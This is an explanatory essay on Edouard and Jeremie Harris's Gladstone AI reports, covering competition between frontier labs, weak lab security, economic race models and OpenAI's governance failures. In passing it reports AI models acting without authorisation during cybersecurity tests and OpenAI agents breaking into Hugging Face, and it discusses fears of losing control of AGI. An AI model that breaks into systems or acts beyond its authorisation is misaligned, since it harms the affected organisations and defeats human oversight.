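# Edouard and Jeremie Harris on competition between frontier AI labs and whether the labs can govern themselves

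## Who the Harrises are and how they gathered their evidence

Edouard and Jeremie Harris are brothers and co-founders of Gladstone AI, a small company that advises the US government on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. They argue that the companies building the most capable AI systems are in a race that pushes them to put speed ahead of safety and security. In their view, the companies cannot correct this themselves because the pressure to keep up outweighs the worries of their own staff and executives. The brothers therefore want the US government to set and enforce rules.

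The Harrises make most of their argument in two documents. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) sets out a plan of action commissioned by the US State Department. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines what the United States would need in order to build and protect superintelligence, meaning AI that is significantly more capable than humans at all tasks.

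The 2024 authors use "frontier lab" for an organisation that builds cutting-edge, general-purpose AI and whose research aims at, or could plausibly lead to, artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their examples are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By AGI they mean a system that can outperform humans across all economic and strategically relevant domains, a higher bar than the common one of matching a person at most tasks. Their two main fears are the use of such a system as a weapon and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system.

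In this debate, safety means keeping an AI system from causing serious harm through its own behaviour or through misuse, such as helping a user design a pathogen. Security means protecting a lab's models, methods and facilities from theft and sabotage, such as a foreign intelligence service copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights has the model and can cheaply remove the lab's safeguards, so a security failure can lead to a safety failure. Self-governance is a lab's attempt to limit its own conduct through its board, internal policies and public promises, with no outside body able to enforce them.

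### From start-ups to government briefings

Jeremie trained as a physicist and, according to Coursalytics' *Jeremie Harris*, left a doctorate on the foundations of quantum mechanics to found a start-up. He and Edouard went on to found several. One went through Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley start-up incubator, while Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, ran it.

The brothers told VentureBeat that their doubts about AI began with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and became serious with GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 convinced them that developers could make models much more capable mainly by making them larger, and that the industry had already made much progress in doing so. They checked the idea with researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and other labs, and left their company soon after. Over the next year they did technical research on AI safety and briefed defence and security leaders in the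 United States, Canada and Britain. Edouard also ran small simulations in which a human agent and an AI agent with different goals compete for the same options.

Harris and Harris write that conversations with friends at OpenAI helped persuade them to take up the subject in 2020. They say they were hearing about confidential training runs while they were still independent researchers, and they offer this as proof of how badly the labs keep secrets. It also explains how two outsiders had such good sources.

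About a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the brothers were running training courses on language models for senior US defence and security officials. They founded Gladstone in 2021 or 2022 (accounts differ) with Mark Beall, who told VentureBeat that he had been head of AI policy at the Defense Department. Jeremie also became well known outside government as a host of the podcast *Last Week in AI*.

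Jeremie told VentureBeat that the founders acted because the US government needed technically informed advice on AI risk from a source independent of big technology companies and groups with ideological biases, and they could see nobody providing it. In TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* (March 2024), he said that the brothers had grown up with the motto "move fast and break things" and loved it, but that it no longer applies when the possible damage is so large. He also feared that a single catastrophe could shut down AI research for everybody.

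Gladstone nonetheless makes money from this risk by selling advice and training to government. Parts of the 2024 plan urge the government to invest heavily in educating officials about AI, and in the 2025 report the brothers offer further briefings at several points where details are redacted. This financial interest doesn't make their findings wrong. They gave up a company of their own before they had the State Department contract, and its $250,000 is a modest sum for a year's work by three people. Still, demand for Gladstone's services depends on officials believing that AI is dangerous, so it matters how far a reader can check the findings without relying on the firm's judgement.

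### Two investigations

The brothers date the first commission to October 2022, while several news reports date it to November. According to TIME, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which handles risks such as chemical and biological weapons, invited bids in October after briefings by Jeremie and Beall. Public records date the contract itself to November. Gladstone delivered a 247-page document on 26 February 2024 and made it public on 11 March. Beall had by then left to start a political fundraising committee for AI safety legislation, which he also launched on 11 March.

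Harris and colleagues say they worked for thirteen months and consulted more than two hundred people from the US, British and Canadian governments, large cloud computing providers, AI safety organisations, and the frontier labs, where the team had both formal and informal contacts. In *Avoiding extinction*, a 2024 GZERO Media interview, Jeremie said the team tried to reach every main body of informed opinion, including people sceptical of AI risk, and that inside the labs it spoke to executives and to policy, safety and capabilities staff. The team also held workshops at which government specialists in weapons of mass destruction challenged its analysis and recommendations to find weak points.

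Edouard wrote when the report came out that the team had begun with "concerns, but no preconceptions" and had looked for reasons to change its mind. That is generous to people who had already left a company over the danger and spent more than a year warning officials about it. The workshops and interviews with sceptics are better evidence of an open mind, though it is unclear how much the team changed in response.

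Many headlines attached the State Department's name to the findings, but the department took care to distance itself from them. The report's first page carries a notice that the authors' views do not reflect those of the department or the US government. An official repeated this to CNN's Matt Egan for his article *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. In June the department told The Washington Times (2024) that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might consult.

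In an online comment in 2025, Edouard recalled strong resistance behind the scenes, in 2023, to printing words such as "extinction" and even "AGI". He did not name the people who resisted. Both words appeared in the published text, and a footnote on the second page defines catastrophic risks as including events that would lead to human extinction. But by his account the authors could push only so far before it became counterproductive, so the text may be milder than what they believed. He wrote that this constraint had gone by 2025.

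The Harrises spent twelve months on their second investigation and consulted over a hundred specialists. They list lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, former special forces operators, people who had run hacking operations for states, constitutional lawyers, data centre builders and export control experts. They also spoke to dozens of congressional offices.

Besides conducting interviews, the brothers visited a data centre in November 2024 with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. The site housed AI computing clusters for a big cloud company. One operator judged that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security estimated that repairs to the facility, worth about $2 billion, would take at least six months, perhaps a year. The public version withholds the location and the method of attack. Even so,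 this is firmer evidence than an opinion about a lab's culture, because people with relevant experience inspected the building and its head of security estimated the repair time.

### The weight of anonymous testimony

Most of what the brothers report about the labs comes from unnamed current and former employees. Jeremie explained in TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* that many of them expected to lose their influence over key decisions if they spoke publicly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discusses an open letter, published three months after the first report, in which current and former lab employees said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. An investigator who accepted only named sources would have heard mainly from executives and press offices.

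The same arrangement makes it hard to tell how common a view is. Jeremie told TIME that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their employers would avoid catastrophe. Such a project is likely to attract worried researchers more than contented ones. The brothers did interview sceptics, but they did not publish how many lab employees they spoke to or how many shared a given concern.

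This was the main complaint of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024). He already agreed with most of the report's picture, but he thought it failed to convince an informed sceptic. In its discussion of whether labs were prepared for loss of control, he found stories from three people. A sceptic could fairly assume, he wrote, that these were the three most worried out of two hundred, and he wanted to know what percentage of those asked thought their lab unprepared. The two hundred also included officials and outside experts who knew nothing of any lab's internal practice, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many were lab employees. Three out of twenty employees would be much stronger evidence than three out of a hundred and fifty.

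The numbers the authors give are rough and come from few people. In December 2023 they asked "a handful" of frontier researchers for the chance that AI would set off a catastrophe during 2024, and the answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. Egan reported that the authors called these estimates informal and probably biased. In 2025 Harris and Harris wrote that alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at between 10 and 80 percent. They based this on discussions with twelve current or former lab researchers. Those with a financial stake in a lab gave much the same answers as those without, which Harris and Harris took as evidence against the suspicion that labs exaggerate the danger to win favourable regulation. Twelve people are too few to support that conclusion, because with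 answers spread so widely, two groups of about six could differ a good deal without anyone noticing.

The claim that foreign states are stealing model weights matters more. It was guarded at first. In 2024 TIME quoted the authors' judgement that attempts at theft would probably succeed unless the government helped the labs directly, "if they have not already". By June of that year Edouard had told The Washington Times that what American labs develop "is just being stolen on a routine basis". The 2025 report cites lab insiders who describe regular theft of leading model weights by nation-states. In support, Harris and Harris list publicly known cases, including an attempt to trick OpenAI employees with fraudulent emails, a former Google engineer who took trade secrets, and Chinese state-backed hackers who obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft. None of these cases is a theft of model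 weights. The insiders may well be right, since neither the thieves nor the labs would be keen to disclose such a theft, but readers have only the insiders' word for it, as reported by the Harrises.

Anonymity also makes it hard for the labs to reply. In 2024 Gladstone refused to say which labs had which problems, to protect its sources, and Google DeepMind responded with a general statement that it takes security seriously. The 2025 report does name OpenAI in places. A former OpenAI researcher described two security holes that together would have let someone access and take the company's most valuable model, and said that managers left them open for months. OpenAI's spokesperson told Billy Perrigo of TIME, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (2025), that it was not clear what the claims referred to and that they seemed outdated. Because details of the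 accusation were blacked out, outsiders can't tell whether that reply was evasive or fair.

The brothers did take some care with their sources. When one researcher gave a damning opinion of a lab's chief executive, they interviewed several other people who had dealt with the executive professionally, and reported that views varied but a majority broadly agreed. They print dissent in footnotes, and when a former OpenAI researcher speculated about the company's motives, they kept his warning that he was guessing. These habits make invention or gross distortion unlikely, but the reader still doesn't know how many people the quoted sources were drawn from.

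Employees have since said some of this under their own names. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 people at frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. With that many signatories, the concern is unlikely to come only from a few malcontents whom Gladstone happened to meet. One of the anonymous employees of 2024 had feared that their lab's containment measures were too weak to hold an AGI. Fortune also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later took steps to pause training while they investigated models that had acted without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. These events support the sources' general worry, but the specific stories they told about which lab ignored which warning are still as hard to check as when the brothers first published them.

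## How competition pushes labs to cut corners

The Harrises attribute the behaviour their sources describe to the labs' incentives. They argue that leaders who sincerely fear the technology may still hurry because they expect their rivals to press on regardless, so the behaviour doesn't require anyone at a lab to be reckless or dishonest. Readers can assess this argument without relying on claims from unnamed employees.

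### From a prize to a race

Labs race because they believe the winner will gain a decisive advantage. Harris and Harris write that American labs think they are about to build superintelligence, which could give whoever controls it an unmatched strategic advantage. In *Securing Superintelligence*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Jeremie called it "the decisive source of strategic advantage, full stop". Edouard was less sure. He said a system that much smarter than its owners would probably follow its own goals, so it might not give a country much of an advantage. But even if superintelligence turns out to give the winner no advantage, the labs will race as long as they believe it will and expect the runner-up to get far less.

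Being careful slows a lab down. If a lab spends three more months testing a model, its rivals gain three months on it, and an engineer who works on security isn't improving the next model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, and that a race would probably draw time and money away from safety research.

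A lab that holds back can't expect to slow the field much. On Limitless, an AI podcast, Jeremie recalled telling Sam Altman that OpenAI did not seem to have safety and security measures in place for where the technology might be going. Jeremie said Altman replied that he wished Google wouldn't race OpenAI so hard. Edouard thought Altman had a point, since everyone might be marginally better off if Google eased up. But with three, four or five frontier labs in the race, he added, "each individual one doesn't really matter all that much".

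Edouard's point is stronger for a lab's pace than for its safety precautions. If one lab in five stops, the others will reach the next level of capability only slightly later. But when a lab prevents its own model from causing an accident, that effort is wasted only if a rival's equally capable but less careful model goes on to cause the same harm.

Much of the damage from an accident or a theft would also fall on people outside the lab, which economists call an external cost. Suppose, for illustration, a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, but the lab responsible could lose at most $10 billion before going bankrupt. A precaution costs $200 million and lowers the chance of the catastrophe by one percentage point. On average it saves society $1 billion but saves the lab only $100 million, so a lab that considers only its own finances won't pay for it. This would be true even if the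 lab had no rivals, but competition makes the problem worse because each precaution also sets the lab back against its rivals.

Each lab therefore takes less care than the public would want, even if its leaders fear the outcome. If they held back, they would fall behind and, as they see it, prevent very little.

### A worked example

A simple game, which is not from the Harrises, shows how two labs can both end up worse off in this way. Each lab chooses to be careful or fast, and the numbers stand for how well it does overall.

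| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Lab A is fast | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by going fast whether B is careful (4 instead of 3) or fast (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 2, although both would have got 3 if they had both been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

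Now suppose a regulator takes 2 points from any lab that goes fast. Against a careful rival, a lab now gets 2 points for going fast instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it gets for being careful. Against a fast rival, it gets 0 for going fast and 1 for being careful. Both labs therefore choose to be careful and get 3 points each, and neither loses any points to the regulator.

The result depends on the penalty being reliable. Going fast is worth one extra point whatever the rival does, so the expected penalty has to be more than 1. A regulator who catches only half the offenders and fines them 2 points imposes an expected penalty of 1, which leaves the labs indifferent. The regulator must also be able to tell whether a lab is going fast or being careful, and must have authority over both labs. If B is in a country outside the regulator's authority, A will be careful and get 1 while B goes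 fast and gets 4.

The example also leaves out a lot. The labs choose once, at the same time, and can't respond to each other later. Both know the payoffs, which cover the labs but not the public. In the example, going fast alone is the best outcome for a lab, but that may not hold if its leaders think the result could kill them too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay published in August 2026, disputes the comparison and lets readers enter their own estimates of the probability of doom.

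### Stolen models

Theft complicates the argument because it can wipe out the lead the labs are racing for. On Limitless, Jeremie said he would bet on America to build AGI or superintelligence first, but that China would steal it immediately, so coming first wouldn't matter. People in the industry often say that they can't stop for safety and security because China would catch up. Edouard told The Washington Times that this was an illusion and that the United States had "no margin" to protect.

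Harris and Harris describe how a lab could lose at the last moment. Chinese intelligence could notice that the lab is close to superintelligence, copy what it needs, sabotage the rest of the lab's work and hand the stolen technology to Chinese companies to finish. National security professionals told them this was a very real possibility.

A lab that wants to win has less reason to invest in security than it might seem, because much of the loss from a theft falls on the country. The lab keeps its copy of the model and can still sell access to it, and its American rivals gain nothing from the theft. The lab may never discover the theft, but it notices at once when security work delays it by a month.

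Insiders gave the brothers many examples of poor security. Jeremie told The Washington Times that lab employees worked on their laptops at the nearest Starbucks, and Gladstone also heard of people using laptops to run experiments on AI models without proper supervision. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all its work. Another example is the two security holes that OpenAI's managers reportedly left open for months. The brothers say executives at some top labs shut down their own researchers' calls for tighter security.

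Some of these examples prove little, even apart from the usual limits of anonymous testimony. Working from a café is normal at American technology companies and matters here only if a thief could reach models or research secrets through the laptop. The joke is evidence only of what some employees suspected. The security holes at OpenAI are more serious because managers apparently knew about them and had time to act.

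Google DeepMind told The Washington Times that safety had always been core to its work and that it would keep following its AI principles. In 2023 it had told members of Congress that it was rethinking what it published because of how China might use it. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper. Harris and Harris conceded in 2025 that most American frontier labs had improved their security somewhat since the first report, though not enough to stay ahead of Chinese operations. So labs can still spend something on security despite competition, even when no law requires it.

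It is also unclear how much the race contributes to the labs' poor security. Edouard described a security official at one lab who was unconcerned about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's own had appeared in China. The official didn't expect a thief to keep a stolen model secret, and was not trading security for speed. Harris and Harris likewise write that most lab executives underestimate how effective state espionage can be.

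A former OpenAI researcher disagreed with the Harrises about his old employer. He thought its leaders understood the danger and didn't care, because they would lose their power and their chance at glory if they fell behind, while the government would "at most slap them on the wrist" for bad security. He said this was a guess. The disagreement matters for policy because good briefings, which Gladstone sells, could solve much of the problem if executives underestimate the danger. If the researcher is right, briefings will change little until poor security hurts a lab more than falling behind does.

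### Economic models of the race

Several economists and political scientists modeled arguments of this kind mathematically in 2026. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) considers firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

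Their model also has a critical number of firms. Below it, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm, even after allowing for the risk of doom. Above it, the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains why in UChicago Harris (2026), an article from the public policy school where two of the three authors work (the school's name has nothing to do with the brothers). A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. This is a stricter form of Edouard's reasoning about three to five labs, and it shows how an executive could warn of extinction and still spend billions on the race without hypocrisy.

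In one respect, though, the model's conclusions are more hopeful than Edouard's. If a firm can credibly commit to going slowly and investing in safety, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Edouard takes the other labs' speed as given, which makes one lab's restraint look almost useless. In practice, such a commitment is hard to make credible because a lab can drop a voluntary promise whenever it becomes expensive. Giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it may also make AGI safer, because they can afford to spend on both speed and safety.

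In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two rival firms would stop developing their technology. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk depends only on how advanced the leader's technology is. Using existing technology carries no such risk, so firms that stop developing can go on earning, but they cannot resume development.

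A firm in this model compares the percentage by which a little more development would raise its profits, if its rival made no further progress, with the risk of disaster over the same period. If another month of work would raise profits by 3 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, the firm continues. Once the monthly risk reaches 3 percent, it is ready to stop.

When each firm can see immediately whether the other has stopped, neither goes beyond the point where the two rates are equal. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop as well. But the firms count only their own lost profits, so this point may come much later than the public would like.

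Fudenberg and Koh then weaken the assumption that firms see everything immediately. If news of a stop travels very slowly, both firms may race forever, in which case disaster is certain. If it travels fairly quickly, both eventually stop, but each would rather wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. They therefore go somewhat past the original stopping point, and the expected overshoot shrinks as the delay gets shorter.

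Whether firms stop racing also depends on how much they trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that would both gain from stopping immediately, but each suspects the other of being a type that will never stop. With little trust, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, either immediate restraint or a race to disaster can be stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. More transparency can do harm when trust is moderate, because a firm that will soon learn what its rival has done is tempted to wait and see before stopping. Restraint becomes stable again once detection is fast enough.

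*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), their second paper, models firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. Racing is the only stable outcome when the disaster risk is low, safety improves slowly and current profits are small. A slower pace is the only stable outcome when the risk and profits are high and safety improves quickly. High profits presumably help because a firm already earning well has more to lose. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, as AI labs often can.

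*Racing to Ruin* also shows that the worked example above describes only one kind of race. When the risk is low compared with the profits from further development, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does, as in the example. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if its rival stops too. Lowering the payoff for a lone fast lab from 4 to 2.5 turns the example into this second kind of race. A lab facing a careful rival now does better by being careful (3 instead of 2.5), but a lab facing a fast rival still does better by going fast. Each lab will therefore be careful without the threat of a penalty if it is confident that the other is being careful.

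All these results follow from assumptions about what firms want, so they show that the Harrises' argument is coherent, not that it describes OpenAI or Google. There is a little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that unsafe choices depended on what the opponent did, who was ahead and how the first round had gone. These findings came from exploratory analysis, not tests planned in advance. The race was also short and simple, and the risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when their choices endanger others.

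### The labs' calls for a joint slowdown

In 2026, the labs' leaders described themselves as in the second kind of race. Fudenberg and Koh recount that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January asked Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

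In June, Anthropic went further in *When AI builds itself*, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one lab would only change which lab was in front. It warned that labs would have an enormous incentive to break an agreement secretly, because whoever continued could inherit the lead. That sounds much more like the original prisoner's dilemma, and it suggests that good intentions wouldn't be enough without inspection. OpenAI's position was that no single lab should decide the pace of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

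In their July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lab employees wanted the US government to back an international effort to build tools for a joint slowdown. They said these tools were needed because every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not yet ask for a slowdown.

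The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but only a minority of lab employees signed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an early count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter or not seen it.

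By September the requests had become more urgent. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Days later Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the rival lab xAI, quickly agreed.

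These statements match what the Harrises had been saying since 2024, and they come from named people with direct knowledge of the pressure. They also let leaders avoid blame for going fast by saying they can't slow down alone. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, said that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

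Labs can sometimes slow down on their own. OpenAI paused training, and Altman said its agents' July break-in at another company, Hugging Face, had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Pachocki promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Pausing after an embarrassing accident is easier than holding back for long while rivals gain ground, but OpenAI's pause shows that competition leaves a lab some room to choose.

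### Rewards for care

Customers, investors and courts may also give labs reasons to be careful. A business won't want an AI agent that deletes its files or leaks its data, and an investor can lose a lot of money if a scandal ruins a lab. A lab that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. In the worked example, a reward of more than 1 point for being careful would work as well as a penalty for going fast.

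Some safety research also improves the product. Pachocki gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He writes that progress on alignment has generally been closely tied to progress in AI as a whole. Mowshowitz thinks that the labs are "massively underinvesting" in alignment and safety even by selfish standards, and that more of this work would increase sales. If he's right, some of the neglect hurts the labs' own business, and a lab could correct it without waiting for its rivals.

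These rewards work best at preventing harms that customers can see and suffer themselves. Customers have little reason to ask whether a foreign government has copied the model, because the service works just as well afterwards. Investors share in the gains if a gamble succeeds, but can lose no more than they put in. Liability could make a lab pay for the harm it does to others, but only if a victim can prove what caused the harm and the lab has enough money. The damage from a catastrophe could exceed any company's assets, and no one will sue over a theft that nobody detects.

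Anthropic has tried harder than most labs to make caution profitable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which a lab shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that companies compete on safety. He also writes that recent months convinced him that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that the labs must also slow down so that prevention can keep up.

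## Why the Harrises think the labs' internal checks fail

The Harrises think the internal checks at frontier labs are too weak. Directors can dismiss a reckless chief executive, safety researchers can find problems before a release, and employees can warn their managers or the government. Competition would do less harm if these people could reliably make a lab slow down. Most of the public evidence up to 2025 concerns OpenAI, so it supports much weaker conclusions about Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

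### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit arm to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board still oversaw the business and, by OpenAI's own account, answered to humanity, not to investors. According to the podcast series *Artificial* (2024), the board had six members in autumn 2023, three from OpenAI and three independent. In principle, the board was a stronger check than most companies have, because its directors were free to put safety ahead of profit.

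On 17 November 2023 the three independent directors and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, fired Altman as chief executive. They also removed him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. They said Altman had not been candid with them, but gave no details. Brockman resigned the same day. He later told Farnam Street that a group met at Altman's house the next morning to design a backup company called Phoenix.

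Microsoft soon announced that Altman and Brockman would run its new AI research unit. It had invested billions in OpenAI and, as Fortune (2023) noted, had rights to OpenAI's existing technology. Within three days, more than seven hundred OpenAI employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman got his job back, according to Columbia Journalism Review. He returned within a week of his dismissal, under a new board.

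The directors had reasons for firing Altman, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. They had been surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he didn't benefit from it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had told board members that she doubted his leadership, and she and Sutskever had helped document his conduct. Yet Murati and other executives later told the board they would quit unless it explained itself or resigned within thirty minutes, and both she and Sutskever signed the staff letter.

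The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but OpenAI was worth little without its staff, who could now leave together for Microsoft. In *I’m on the Newsroom Robots podcast, with thoughts on the OpenAI board*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) thought the letter weakened OpenAI's image as an independent group keeping AI out of corporate hands. The employees overruled the directors whose job was to restrain the lab's leaders, though people often hope that employees will provide that restraint themselves.

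Jeremie's podcast, Last Week in AI, covered the crisis as it happened in *OpenAI CEO FIRED* (2023) and *OpenAI CEO UN-FIRED* (2023), but the published episode notes list only the topics, not his opinions. The brothers give their view in their 2025 report, in a footnote about the board that followed. A former OpenAI researcher told them the board's function was "to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees told them they disagreed. The brothers' own judgement is milder. They think such oversight would be fine at an ordinary software company but is too weak for one that says it is aiming to build a superintelligence.

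Others blame the old board more than the system. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, called it "a kooky board that was doing kooky things". Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* argues that the directors overreached and failed because they didn't explain their reasons, but that they did win a new governance structure, with Altman and Brockman off the board.

That gain was partly temporary. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board when OpenAI announced the results of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. According to that summary, the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

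If the review is right, the dispute in which the company defeated its directors was not about safety. It still matters for the Harrises' argument because a future board with a better reason to fire its chief executive would face the same threat of a walkout. But staff who backed Altman against an unexplained accusation might not back a chief executive the board had caught hiding a dangerous model.

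In 2024 Jeremie told GZERO Media that competitive pressure increasingly led labs to recruit people more interested in advancing capabilities than in addressing risks. But he also said that many executives and staff wanted a more balanced approach, which he saw as an opportunity for the government. His view was therefore that the people in the labs who cared about safety needed outside help.

### Computing power for the Superalignment team

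In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. Safety researchers need computing power for experiments, but product teams need it too, so a share promised in advance should have spared the researchers from repeatedly having to argue for it.

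The team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in Summify's *Jan Leike*. He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

Harris and Harris infer from these departures that OpenAI had not been keeping its commitment. They use the case to argue that the government would have to pay for much of the research on controlling a superintelligence, because that research earns a lab little money. Labs use today's control techniques mostly to protect their brands, for example by stopping a model from saying something controversial.

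The departures alone are weak evidence of a broken promise. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier and had other obvious reasons to leave. Leike's complaint is better evidence because he led the team and named computing power as a problem. In May 2024, about half a dozen people familiar with the team also told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power and had never given it close to the promised share. These sources were also anonymous, but they could observe a shortage of computing power more easily than a company's motives.

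The promise was also weaker than it sounded. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount, so it could have kept its word while spending a shrinking share on the problem as its total grew. If the total doubled every year, the share would fall from 20 percent to 2.5 percent in three years. OpenAI also had until 2027 to deliver, and outsiders had no way to check its progress.

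Platformer describes a familiar pattern at technology companies. Executives favour a safety team for a while, then lose enthusiasm and gradually cut its funding as commercial incentives take over. When some of its members speak out, the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Platformer's earlier examples are Meta, where Frances Haugen became a whistleblower, and Google's AI ethics team after the company fired the researcher Timnit Gebru.

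A company could defend such a reorganisation by saying that safety researchers are more useful beside the people who build the models, but this would be less convincing if it were also reducing its total safety effort. In April 2025, the notes to *GPT 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Ironwood, Claude Max* (2025), an episode of Last Week in AI that Jeremie co-hosted, mentioned concerns inside and outside OpenAI that it was cutting resources for safety testing.

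### Employees who speak up

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, wrote an internal memo criticising what he considered OpenAI's poor security. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had shared the memo with some of the directors, and that the company later told him it was a major reason for dismissing him instead of giving him a warning. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive.

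An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation", and that the company disagreed with his description of its security. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can dismiss someone for a real breach of its rules and still apply those rules more strictly to a person who has annoyed his managers. Harris and Harris mention both the memo and the alleged leak, then black out several lines, so readers can't see what else they learned about the case.

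The case exposes a tension in the brothers' argument. They complain that secrets leak out of the labs far too easily, but they also object when labs silence people with security concerns. A lab that took leaks seriously would punish employees for sending internal documents to outsiders, and from outside it is hard to tell whether a lab is preventing leaks or silencing concerns. One former researcher told the brothers that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. A lab could call that leak prevention, though talking to national security officials is very different from talking to a competitor or a journalist.

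The evidence about OpenAI's exit agreements is much clearer, because the company itself changed them. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, departing employees had to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising OpenAI publicly and from revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned.

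Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, refused to sign when he left in 2024 because he wanted to keep his right to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say. His equity was worth about $1.7 million to $2 million by press estimates, and he said it made up roughly 85 percent of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

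On 17 May Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation into the agreements. The next day Altman announced that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the provisions that allowed the company to do so, but Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved them. OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreements and released most former employees from it. More than five hundred people may have signed the agreements.

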